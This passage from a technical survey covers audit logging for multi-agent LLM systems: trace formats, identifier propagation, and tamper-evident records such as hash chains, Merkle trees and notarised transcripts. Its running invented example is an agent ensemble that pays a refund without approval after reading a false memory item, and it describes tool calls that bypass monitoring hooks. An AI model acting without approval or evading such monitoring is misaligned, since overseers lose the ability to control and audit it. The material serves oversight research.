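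Other measurements suggest that writing a record takes much less time than checking a call. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system gateway for calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. The gateway took 358 milliseconds to check a call's meaning, about 490,000 times as long as it took to write the audit record. However, it doesn't save every record to disk immediately.

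| System | What the measurement covers | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Complete check of a tool call | 8.3 ms median |
| AgentSight | Monitoring of a whole task | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| *Governed MCP* | Writing one audit record | 0.00073 ms; about 1 ms more to save it to disk |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing one audit record in memory | 0.039 to 0.056 ms |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing one audit record to a database | 6.34 ms median, from 20 measurements |

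These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In both cases where the table compares temporary and permanent storage, permanent storage accounts for most of the write time. Nian and colleagues give a typical range of 1 to 30 seconds for a model response. Even the slowest of these writes is short by comparison, so speed is a poor reason for the airline to leave payments unlogged.

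### Combining the two positions

Each position provides different evidence about e8:

| Position | Evidence it can provide | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the framework | The selection at e7, the workspace version and the proposed arguments | Calls made outside the code with hooks |
| Tool gateway | The executed arguments, the policy decision and the result | Calls that go around the gateway; why the agent acted |
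| Operating-system probe | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The purpose of an action; effects on other computers |

Wang and colleagues found that most of the logging systems they surveyed work from inside the framework, and that few also work from outside it. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes one that does both. A hook intercepts each tool call before it runs, while a separate program between the agent and the model scans the model's responses for tool requests that bypass the hook.

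The airline could combine a hook and a gateway by having the scaffold create the call identifier before e8 and send it with the request. The hook would log that identifier with the proposal and the workspace version, and the gateway would log it with the executed amount. An auditor could then join the two entries and also look for calls that appear in only one log. Without a shared identifier, the auditor would have to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable when the airline pays several refunds of 180 euros on the same afternoon.

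### Where chains break

Logs often omit the links between events. Ma and colleagues examined 100 traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection of multi-agent runs. The traces came from seven frameworks and had a median of 15 steps, and each contained at least one step without a named recipient.

When a message's recipient was unknown, Ma and colleagues' import program left it unknown rather than assuming it was the next agent to speak. They chose this because an agent may speak next without having received the previous message. For example, two agents might be answering the same coordinator in turn.

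The finding doesn't show how many steps lack a recipient, and some of those steps may not have been messages to a particular agent. The researchers also drew roughly equal numbers of traces from each combination of framework and task, so the sample doesn't reflect how often companies use each framework. But recipients are missing in more than one framework. An investigator may have no reliable way to find out which agents received a false statement, such as the approval in m17.

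Chains also break when related records sit in separate logs. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's entry for a third email lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records, and the authorisation server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its data to new storage. The agent's entry survives, but nobody can tell whether a person approved the email.

Copying text between systems can have the same effect. Nian and colleagues mention that pasting agent outputs into reports or forwarding them to ticketing systems strips out the details of how the agents produced them. When several companies supply parts of an ensemble, each may hold only part of the trace.

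### Passing on a trace identifier

To keep the chain together, each component has to pass the trace identifier to the next. Suppose the coordinator asks a payment company to refund the customer, and the payment company instructs a bank:

1. The airline's scaffold creates the trace identifier T-204 when the customer's request arrives.
2. The coordinator's request to the payment company is span A. The request carries both T-204 and A, usually as extra fields outside the text that a model reads.
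3. The payment company keeps T-204, creates its own span B and records A as the parent.
4. It sends T-204 and B to the bank, which creates span C with B as the parent.

An investigator can later collect all entries with T-204 and follow the parents from C back to A, even though three organisations wrote them. This works only if the payment company cooperates:

| What the payment company does | What the investigator finds |
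|---|---|
| Records span B and passes on T-204 and B | A connected chain from the airline to the bank |
| Starts a new trace | One trace that ends at the airline's request and another that begins at the payment company, with no link between them |
| Passes on T-204 and A unchanged and records nothing | A chain in which the bank appears to have received its instruction directly from the airline |
| Passes on T-204 and B but loses its own log | A bank entry whose parent is missing, which reveals the gap |

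A system can easily start a new trace by mistake. AgentTrace's wrapper, for instance, creates new identifiers unless it has existing ones to continue. Each company's log can then look complete even though the trace is broken, and the bank can't repair the break by keeping better records of its own. The risk of losing the identifier also grows with each handover. If a request passes between organisations four times and the identifier survives each handover 95% of the time, it survives all four only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time.

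The airline can prepare for this by storing a second reference, such as the payment receipt number, that the payment company needs for its own business even if it ignores the trace identifier. If both companies log the receipt number, an investigator can use it to reconnect the two traces.

Anyone who receives the trace identifier T-204 can copy it into an unrelated request, so the payment company shouldn't treat it as evidence that the airline approved a refund. Permissions and approvals need their own protected records. The identifier also doesn't prove that a message arrived. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes that the receiving organisation issue a signed receipt when it accepts a message. In its tests, the checking program accepted messages without a receipt if the policy made receipts optional and rejected them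 if the policy required one. A missing receipt is therefore informative only if the organisations agreed in advance to issue receipts.

Some links need to connect one trace to another. Item m17 came from case C-118, which had its own run and trace identifier, so a search for T-204 would find the retrieval at e2 but not the event that created m17. If the memory store keeps the earlier run's trace identifier with the item, the investigator can go to that run and find out who wrote "refund approved by supervisor" and which refund it referred to. Approvals need a similar link when a supervisor responds the next day, after the original run has ended and another has taken over the case.

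## Choosing a trace format

An investigator can follow a refund through an airline, a payment company and a bank only if all three write their records in a format the investigator can read. Several published formats could hold the invented refund run, but they were designed for different uses.

| Format | Main purpose | Basic unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Monitoring running services | Span | In development |
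| OpenInference | Monitoring and debugging applications that use language models | Span | Open-source specification from Arize AI |
| Inspect log | Evaluating models and agents | Attempt at a test case, with its events | Part of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software |
| Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) | Exchanging agent runs between tools | Step | Versioned specification; each file names its version |
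| Agent Data Protocol (ADP) | Combining training data for agents | Action or observation | Research format from 2025 |
| W3C PROV | Recording where things came from | Graph of things, activities and responsible parties | Web standard since 2013 |

### Formats for running services

OpenTelemetry's conventions are a shared vocabulary for describing spans. Each span's details are in attributes, which are named values such as `gen_ai.tool.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists nine standard operations, including calling a model, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents. A tool call has standard attributes for its identifier, arguments and result.

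OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires few of these attributes. A span for invoking an agent must always include only the operation name and the model provider. The agent's name and the conversation ID are required only if available, and the messages are optional, partly for privacy reasons. A log can therefore follow the conventions and show little more than that an agent ran.

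Operators of live services also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. In OpenTelemetry, certain attributes should be set when a span starts because software may use them to decide whether to keep the span. If the airline kept a random 10% of its traces, the trace of any given wrong payment would have a 90% chance of being missing. An airline that expects audits should keep all its payment traces.

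OpenInference adds a different vocabulary to the same OpenTelemetry spans. Each span has a kind, such as agent, tool, retriever or guardrail, and general fields for its input and output. A program built for OpenTelemetry can store these spans but may not be able to interpret the OpenInference fields.

### Are OpenTelemetry's conventions stable?

Stability matters because a program that checks logs will stop working properly if the field names change. Business Tech Navigator reported in June 2026 that the generative AI conventions had become stable. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes the core attributes for chat models as stable or close to it.

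The project's own pages don't support either claim. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed the conventions' status as "Development". *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gave the same status to every attribute specific to generative AI. The only stable attributes on the span for a model call were general ones for errors and server addresses.

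In June, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository without declaring them stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) explains that version 1.42.0 of the core conventions made the move so that the generative AI definitions could develop at their own pace. OpenTelemetry (2026) had created the repository on 5 May, and its introductory file had a heading for the address of the published schema with nothing under it. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now contains only a notice of the move, and a similar notice has replaced each stability label in the old list of attributes.

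Wang, who writes for the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, checked the new repository on 21 August and found that its status was still "Development" and it had no official release. *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026), a Chinese-language blog post from October, also described the conventions as unstable. The report of stability in June was therefore wrong. Business Tech Navigator also lists an attribute, `gen_ai.tool.status`, that doesn't appear in the project's own list.

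### Formats for evaluations and training data

Inspect logs a whole evaluation in one file, which contains the task, the model, the settings, the results and a record of each attempt at a test case. Each attempt has a sequence of events, including model calls, tool calls, changes to state, approvals, errors and limits. Inspect stores each change to state as a difference rather than a full snapshot. Its approval event records the approver and the decision, but the approver can be a program, so an auditor can't assume that a human gave every approval.

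ATIF comes from Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks. It represents a run as a list of steps, each from the system, the user or the agent. An agent step can contain a message, recorded reasoning and tool calls, and each tool result can point to the call that produced it. A result can also refer to a separate file that records a sub-agent's run. Free-form fields hold anything the format doesn't define.

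ADP has a simpler structure because its purpose is to train agents. It represents a run as a sequence of actions (function calls, code and messages) and observations (text or web pages). It has a free-form field for the whole run, but no custom event for recording a selection at the point in the sequence where it occurred.

PROV describes a graph instead of a sequence. Its nodes are entities (such as documents), activities that use or produce entities, and agents, which are responsible for activities. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the airline's supervisor would also be one. PROV-AGENT, an extension from 2025, adds types for AI agents, prompts, model calls and tool executions.

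### Coverage of the refund events

The next table shows how these formats handle the eight kinds of event an ensemble needs to log. "Defined" means the format has an event or field for that kind of event. "Custom" means the airline could add one within the format's rules, and "absent" means the format has no suitable place for it. "Message" refers to a message between agents, with a sender and a recipient.

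| Event | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | Inspect | ATIF | ADP | PROV with PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace update | Custom | Custom | Defined | Custom | Absent | Custom |
| Candidate selection | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Absent | Custom |
| Tool call | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Memory read | Defined, unreleased | Custom | Custom | Custom | Absent | Custom |
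| Memory write | Defined, unreleased | Custom | Custom | Custom | Absent | Custom |
| Message | Custom | Custom | Custom | Custom | Absent | Custom |
| Approval | Custom | Custom | Defined | Custom | Absent | Custom |
| Termination | Custom | Custom | Defined | Custom | Absent | Defined |

All six formats can record a tool call, but none has a standard event for choosing between candidates. If an ensemble searches its memory through a tool, any of the formats can record the search as a tool call, but readers then need the tool's name to tell that the retrieved text came from memory. The two entries for OpenTelemetry's memory events rely on Wang's description of the new repository because the older attribute list has none for memory.

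OpenTelemetry partly covers selection when one model call produces several answers. It has a field for the number of answers requested and stores each answer as a separate message. If the airline generated its three proposals this way, a log with message recording switched on would include all three but not show which one was selected.

OpenTelemetry also has a field called `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, which gives the reason a model stopped generating text and is easy to mistake for a termination criterion. A value of "stop" in the coordinator's last message at e9 would mean that the model had finished writing, not that the ensemble had finished the task. PROV comes closer to recording a termination criterion, because it can name what triggered the end of an activity, such as that message.

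### Three events in OpenTelemetry

The following JSON shows the memory search at e2, the selection at e7 and the payment at e8. It simplifies OpenTelemetry's storage format and leaves out times and the model provider. Fields that begin with `gen_ai.` come from the conventions, and those that begin with `airline.` are additions.

```json
[
  {
    "trace_id": "T-204",
    "span_id": "e2",
    "parent_span_id": "run",
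    "name": "retrieval refund_memory",
    "attributes": {
      "gen_ai.operation.name": "retrieval",
      "gen_ai.data_source.id": "refund_memory",
      "gen_ai.retrieval.query.text": "supervisor approval for refund",
      "gen_ai.retrieval.documents": [{"id": "m17", "score": 0.81}],
      "airline.memory.customer_filter": "none",
      "airline.memory.item_case": "C-118",
      "airline.memory.item_customer": "77"
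    }
  },
  {
    "trace_id": "T-204",
    "span_id": "e7",
    "parent_span_id": "run",
    "name": "select_candidate",
    "links": [
      {"trace_id": "T-204", "span_id": "e4"},
      {"trace_id": "T-204", "span_id": "e5"},
      {"trace_id": "T-204", "span_id": "e6"}
    ],
    "attributes": {
      "gen_ai.operation.name": "select_candidate",
      "airline.selection.scores": [0.62, 0.58, 0.41],
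      "airline.selection.winner": "e4",
      "airline.selection.rule": "highest score; earlier proposal wins ties",
      "airline.workspace.version_read": 2
    }
  },
  {
    "trace_id": "T-204",
    "span_id": "e8",
    "parent_span_id": "e7",
    "name": "execute_tool refund_tool",
    "attributes": {
      "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
      "gen_ai.tool.name": "refund_tool",
      "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-1",
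      "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
        "case": "C-204", "customer": "31", "amount_eur": 180
      },
      "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"status": "paid", "receipt": "R-88"},
      "airline.call.attempt": 1,
      "airline.approval.ref": "none"
    }
  }
]
```

The identifiers, span names and links are part of OpenTelemetry's general trace format. Real identifiers are long hexadecimal numbers, so the airline would need another field for its own event numbers.

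At e2, the standard fields contain the query, the item's identifier and its score, but the owner of m17 is in an added field. At e7, nearly everything is in added fields. The operation has a standard field, but its value, `select_candidate`, is the airline's own name, which OpenTelemetry permits when no standard operation applies.

The standard fields at e8 contain the amount, but only `airline.approval.ref` shows that the approval is missing. A general-purpose program that ignored the added fields would find a successful payment of 180 euros and no sign of a breach. The airline therefore has to publish a description of the fields it added, including what "none" means, along with the log.

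### Trees and shared workspaces

A parent-child tree works well for nested calls. If the coordinator calls a payment agent, which calls the refund tool, which contacts the payment company, each operation has one obvious parent. The tree also shows how long each operation took and where an error began.

A shared workspace doesn't fit a tree, because one reader can depend on several writers. The selection at e7 depends on three proposals and on version 2 of the workspace, which contains the customer's request from e1 and the stray approval from e3. But in OpenTelemetry, e7 can have only one parent. If the airline made e4 the parent because the refund won, the tree would make it look as if the other two proposals played no part in the selection.

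Links solve part of this problem. A span can link to any number of others, including spans in different traces. In the example, e7 has links to all three proposals, and the airline could add one to e3. The search at e2 could also link to the run for case C-118, where m17 originated. But a link alone shows only that two spans are related, so the airline would need its own labels to distinguish "read this text" from "considered this proposal".

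In PROV, these distinctions are part of the graph. The start of the refund run would include the following relations:

- version 2 of the workspace derives from version 1 and from m17;
- the activity at e3 generated version 2;
- the activities at e4 and e5 used version 2, while e6 used version 1;
- the selection at e7 used all three proposals.

An investigator can start from m17 and follow these relations forward to version 2, the refund and voucher proposals, the selection and the payment. The proposal to ask a human isn't on this path, because its author had read version 1. The path shows only what m17 could have influenced.

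Each version of the workspace needs its own node. If the graph had a single node called "workspace", it would contain a path from every writer to every reader, and m17 would appear to have influenced the proposal to ask a human.

Version nodes also reduce the number of links. Suppose components write to a workspace 500 times, and 40 components then read it. Linking every reader to every earlier write takes 40 × 500 = 20,000 links. If each version points to the one before it and each reader points to the version it read, the log needs 500 + 40 = 540 links.

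The airline can build such a graph without replacing its spans with PROV, as long as every span records the workspace versions it read and wrote. A program can then build the graph later. Changing the format won't recover version numbers that the spans didn't record.

### Converting between formats

A common trace format reduces the number of converters needed. If 13 sources of agent runs use different formats and three tools each need their own, converting every source directly for every tool takes 13 × 3 = 39 converters. Converting through a common format takes 13 + 3 = 16. This is the main argument for ADP, a common format into which 13 existing datasets have been converted. Models trained on the combined data performed about 20% better on average than the same models without that training.

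This result shows that the converted runs were useful for training, but not that the conversion preserved everything an auditor needs. A model can learn to issue refunds from examples that omit who approved each refund. If the airline converted its refund run to ADP, the payment at e8 would remain as an action, but the selection at e7 would have no event of its own. A reader might then conclude that the ensemble never considered an alternative.

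A conversion can also keep every value but change what it means. Wang and colleagues conclude that logs with the same structure don't necessarily have the same meaning. Wang of TrueFoundry similarly distinguishes moving data between systems from agreeing on what the data means. Two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry data but disagree about what counts as a model call.

The OpenTelemetry conventions include a separate field for a human-readable label because an evaluation score of 1 could mean "relevant" under one scoring system and "not relevant" under another. Their field for the model provider may name the wrong company, because several providers offer their models through an interface designed by OpenAI. If the airline's software recognises only the interface, it may record "openai" for a model that another company ran.

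Token counts can go wrong in the same way. OpenTelemetry's field for input tokens should include tokens the provider reused from a cache. If a provider reports 100 new tokens and 50 cached ones separately, the correct value is 150. If a converter copies only the 100, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the run stayed within a limit of 120 tokens.

A label for a memory search can be equally unreliable. An OpenTelemetry package for LangChain at first labelled every use of a retriever as a memory search, although LangChain's retrievers also search ordinary collections of documents. Its developers changed the default label to "retrieval" and kept the memory label for cases where the metadata explicitly identifies a memory store. Without that metadata, the search at e2 would look the same as a search of the airline's policy manual, and a reader could mistake m17 for official policy.

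Different versions of one format can also cause problems. Under the conventions as of April, existing packages that used version 1.36.0 or earlier were supposed to keep the old field names unless the operator switched on the newer ones. Two airlines with the same up-to-date software could therefore produce logs with different field names.

A converter also has to do more than rename fields. OpenTelemetry replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed the standard value for the company xAI from `xai` to `x_ai`. The old fields for prompts and completions have no direct replacement.

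Fngi warns that a monitoring page that filters by an old name may miss data after an update without reporting an error. The same could happen in an audit. Suppose the airline issued 400 refunds in a month and its software changed a field name halfway through. An auditor who searched under the new name might find only 200 refunds and have no reason to suspect there were more. Comparing the total with the airline's bank statements would reveal the problem.

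Software can also record the same call twice. If a framework creates a span for each tool call and the airline adds a wrapper that does the same, one refund appears as two. An auditor can recognise the duplicate if both spans carry the same call identifier.

### Checking a conversion

Some tools check whether a log follows the conventions. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes a test for OpenInference software that can write OpenTelemetry's attributes alongside its own. The test runs the software against simulated model providers that return fixed responses. It then sends the resulting traces to Weaver, OpenTelemetry's checking tool, and lists which standard attributes are present or missing.

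Writing both sets of attributes is safer than replacing one with the other, because a mistake in the conversion doesn't destroy the original. The test can also catch a missing field, but not a value that has the right form and is incorrect, such as customer 31 recorded as the owner of m17 instead of customer 77.

Another common check is to convert a log to another format and back, then compare the result with the original. If either conversion drops e7, the two logs won't match. But the check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a converter swaps the proposed and executed amounts of a refund, and the reverse converter swaps them back. The final log will match the original, even though both amounts are wrong in the intermediate version.

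For a better test, the airline could take runs with known answers and have an auditor check approvals, amounts and the owners of memory items in both the original and converted logs. Whatever the result, the airline should keep the original log and record the converter's version.

### Standardise now or wait

One reason to adopt a standard early is the work created by not having one. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes a fragmented field in which some frameworks have built-in recording and others depend on outside tools. Supporting a new framework means finding where to attach hooks, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and updating it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports an attempt to give much of this work to a team of agents, with engineers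 reviewing the plan and the finished code.

Much of the burden of incompatible trace formats falls on outsiders. A regulator that supervises ten airlines with ten private formats needs ten converters before it can compare how the airlines handle large refunds. A company can also find it hard to leave a supplier if only that supplier's tools can read the company's old logs.

The case for waiting is also strong, because designers often learn which fields work only after people have used them. Greptime (2026), another monitoring company, reports that OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions changed in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Earlier versions created a separate event for each message, and long conversations produced so many small events that users found them hard to search and connect. If the project had frozen that design, every later tool would have had to support it.

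The later releases also added information an auditor would want, such as details of tool calls in 1.38 and a span for retrieval in 1.40. Fngi describes the conventions as fairly mature for single model calls but incomplete for cooperation between agents. Freezing the standard now would leave out much of what distinguishes an ensemble from a single model.

Delay doesn't guarantee a better standard, though. *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)* (Duggan, 2026) praises OpenTelemetry for staying neutral between suppliers, but criticizes its long discussions, many "experimental" labels and excess of ways to do the same thing. Duggan also says that support for some programming languages has lagged years behind support for others. While a standard is unfinished, companies may build private formats that become expensive to replace.

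The two sides disagree less about particular fields than about whole formats. Tool calls are ready for a common standard because all six formats already record them, and auditors need the tool, arguments and result whatever the ensemble's design. Identifiers for traces and calls are equally good candidates because companies can't connect their logs without them.

Forcing candidate selection into one structure would be premature, because a vote, a debate and a scoring rule need different fields. Companies can use their own fields for now, as long as they publish the definitions and keep them under version control. Approvals deserve priority over selection because many organisations have rules like the airline's, and the necessary fields (approver, time, case and scope) don't depend on how the ensemble makes decisions.

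### A choice by purpose

The choice of format should follow from the main use of the log:

| Purpose | Format | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and audit a running ensemble | OpenTelemetry | Approvals, selections, workspace versions, sources of memory items and termination criteria |
| Monitor a system that already uses OpenInference | OpenInference, with OpenTelemetry's attributes alongside | The same fields |
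| Evaluate an ensemble on test cases | Inspect | Candidate selections and memory events |
| Exchange runs between benchmark tools | ATIF | Workspace versions, approvals and selections in its free-form fields |
| Train agents on runs from many sources | ADP | A reference to the original log |
| Trace information through many writers or several runs | PROV | Types for workspace versions, memory items, proposals and approvals |

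An organisation that needs its logs for more than one purpose should record them in the format that preserves the most detail and convert them to other formats as needed. The airline would use OpenTelemetry for its live refunds, because the payment company and the bank can continue the same trace. It could build a PROV graph from those records when an investigator needs to follow m17. Starting with ADP would be a mistake, because no converter could later restore the selection at e7 or the approval field at e8.

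Until OpenTelemetry releases a stable version of its conventions, the airline should also record in every log which version it used. The airline's own fields need a version too, because if it later changes "none" in the approval field to mean "not checked", an auditor will have to know which refunds came before the change.

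## Detecting missing and altered records

An altered log can mislead an auditor even if it follows the required format. Suppose that a week after the 180-euro refund in the invented example, an airline employee replaces "none" in the approval reference at e8 with a supervisor's name. A program that checks the rule on large refunds would then report that the airline had complied.

An auditor needs a log to have three properties, and e8 could lack any one of them:

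| Property | Meaning | How e8 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The entry is the same as when the system wrote it | An employee adds a supervisor's name a week later |
| Complete | Every event that should have an entry has one | The refund tool pays without creating an entry |
| True | The entry matches what happened | The scaffold writes a supervisor's name at the time of payment, although nobody approved it |

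Cryptography mainly helps with the first property. It would preserve a false name recorded at the time of payment just as well as a correct one, so the auditor would still have to compare the entry with other evidence, such as the approval system's records.

Unaltered evidence can also belong to the wrong run. Gao (2026) tested this in *AgentEval*, a different evaluation system from the one of the same name by Guo and colleagues, using 48 views of the evidence from six agent runs. Checks that looked only for changes in the stored bytes missed 36 faults in which the evidence no longer matched the run, specification or software version under assessment. The airline should therefore include the run, case and rule version in the protected part of each record.

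### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No check for changes | Anyone with write access can edit e8 unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Nothing in the entries reveals an edit by someone who gets around the storage rules |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints |
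| 3: signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the key can sign a second version |

The last column adds to their definitions because the scale ranks mechanisms but doesn't account for who controls them. If the airline keeps its own signing key, its log is at level 3, but the airline could still rewrite the log and sign it again. An append-only log held by an independent company might protect a customer better.

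Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had cryptographic protection or any other way to reveal tampering. Their own tool, Aegis, signs and chains its records while it checks each tool call.

An entry has to be protected from the moment the system writes it. If an employee edits e8 on Monday and the airline signs the log on Tuesday, the signature protects the edited version. Nian and colleagues make the same point about any log signed after it is written.

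### A hash chain from e1 to e9

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A hash chain for the refund run works as follows:

1. The recorder calculates h₁, the hash of e1.
2. It stores h₁ in e2, then hashes e2 together with h₁ to get h₂.
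3. It continues in this way to e9, whose hash, h₉, is the head of the chain.

In general, hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ is concatenation.

Suppose an employee edits e7 so that the selector appears to have read version 1 of the workspace, which didn't yet contain m17. With invented, shortened hashes, the end of the chain would change like this:

| Entry | Original hash | After editing e7 only | After recalculating the chain |
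|---|---|---|---|
| e6 | 4c1a | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| e7 | 9be0 | 5a72 | 5a72 |
| e8 | 27d5 | 27d5 (still contains 9be0 for e7) | c808 |
| e9 | e31f | e31f | 16fb |

If the employee edits only e7, the auditor's program finds that e7 now hashes to 5a72, while e8 still contains 9be0. But the employee can recalculate the last three hashes in a fraction of a second, which makes the chain consistent again. The auditor can then detect the edit only if someone outside the airline has kept the old head, e31f.

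Deleting the last entries is even easier. The employee deletes e8 and e9 and presents 9be0 as the head, and the remaining entries form a valid chain that contains no payment. The airline should therefore send the head to an outsider as soon as the run ends. If the outsider has only 4c1a, the head after e6, the airline can still rewrite everything from e7 onwards undetected.

A digital signature shows who signed a head. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the airline signs e31f and later signs 16fb for the same run, an auditor who kept both signed heads has proof of two conflicting versions. The airline could blame an outsider only by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

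An honest log can fail these checks if the same content is written in a different way. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that JSON allows this, for example by changing the order of the fields, and that each version gives a different hash. They instead use a binary format with fixed rules for field order and numbers. A chain can also mislead a reader because it forces parallel events into a single sequence. The order of e4, e5 and e6 might show only which proposal reached the recorder first, so their system can label events that ran at the same time.

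### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

With a chain, an auditor who has the head and e7 also needs every later entry to prove that e7 belongs to the log. A Merkle tree shortens this proof. For e1 to e8, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. To check e7 against the root, the auditor needs only three more values: the hash of e8, the combined hash of e5 and e6, and the combined hash of e1 to e4.

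A proof for a log of n entries contains log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, log₂ n is about 19.9, so the proof contains 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes.

The root needs a home outside the airline, just as the head of a chain does. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options:

| Where the value goes | How it works | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator signs the value and delivers it | The signing key |
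| Transparency log | A public register uses a Merkle tree so that others can check its additions | The operator of the register |
| Timestamping authority | An outside organisation signs the value with the time | The authority |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the value in a shared public record | That the network keeps working |

An outside timestamp shows that a value existed by a certain time. This prevents the airline from inventing the whole log after a customer complains, but not from entering false information before the timestamp. The airline could also timestamp two versions and later present the more convenient one. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues count the earlier value as the valid one and treat a later conflicting value as evidence of misconduct.

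They recommend a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. If they have, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. An airline could agree on an intermediary with its auditor in advance, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. Even a blockchain requires some coordination, because an auditor has to know which account belongs to the airline. Someone also has to keep the entries, because nobody can recover a lost entry from its hash.

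### Agent Flight Recorder

The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines these methods. It records each action from the proposal through policy checks and human approval to the result, but deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It groups events into batches, which had 100 events each in most of the tests, and calculates a Merkle root Mₜ for each batch. It then links the batches:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

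The system publishes Rₜ, a 32-byte value, on a blockchain along with a reference to the previous value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the reference published with the next value no longer matches the value before it.

The researchers attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each setup detected the change:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside publication |
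|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, consistent version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, because no later entry contained that event's hash. The final event was one of the ten positions tested, so the 90% detection rate understates detection of random edits, which would hit the last event only once in 10,000 attempts. The bottom row is more relevant when outsiders don't trust the operator, because an operator can recalculate all its hashes and roots to produce a second, consistent version of the log.

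The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON, so the protection and extra fields added about 27 microseconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. Preparing the transaction at the end of a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but an operator could do this in the background. These figures come mainly from synthetic events on a single machine. The overhead was also small in a replay of five real coding-agent runs, but those runs contained only 38 events in total.

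*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a chained record for every transfer of state and uses the 512-byte figure to estimate storage. A run with 1,000 transfers would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte daily. The nine events of the refund run would take less than 5 kB.

Publishing values more often costs more but gives an intruder less time to rewrite recent entries. At one event per second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds with batches of 100 and about 17 minutes with batches of 1,000. With batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing values for 100,000 events would cost \$6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees.

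The researchers also acknowledge that none of this makes new entries trustworthy after an intruder has taken over the recorder's computer. An auditor could still rely on the entries published before the takeover.

### Proof that a response came from a model

Agent Flight Recorder protects an entry after the airline writes it, but the airline could have invented the model response recorded in it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by attaching evidence of origin to each component's output. An identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one.

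An operator can use notarised transcripts for calls to a commercial model without the model provider having to change anything. The agent's computer and an outside notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the provider, so neither can complete it alone, but only the agent's computer can read the messages. Afterwards, the notary signs a value that commits the operator to the transcript, and the operator can reveal selected parts to an auditor.

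A cheaper option sends the call through an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The enclave relays the messages and certifies them. Unlike the notary, it handles them as readable text, so it is better suited to public information such as market prices. The researchers measured both methods with short messages:

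| Model | Direct call | Enclave | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues say the notary's overhead is typically below three times the direct call. That holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceeded that limit. The delay grows because each call repeats the conversation so far. They suggest summarising older messages, but this would make it even more important for the airline to log the original text.

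They also built a trading agent that used the enclave for price data and the notary for decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds through the enclave, and either delay would be acceptable for a refund.

The operator can still choose which responses to reveal. For example, the airline could ask the model about a refund ten times and submit only the notarised response it liked best. It could also reuse an old proof, because the design doesn't show how recent a response is. The prototype covers only a single agent that calls its tools one after another, so nobody has yet shown that the design works for an ensemble.

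### A signing key outside the agent's reach

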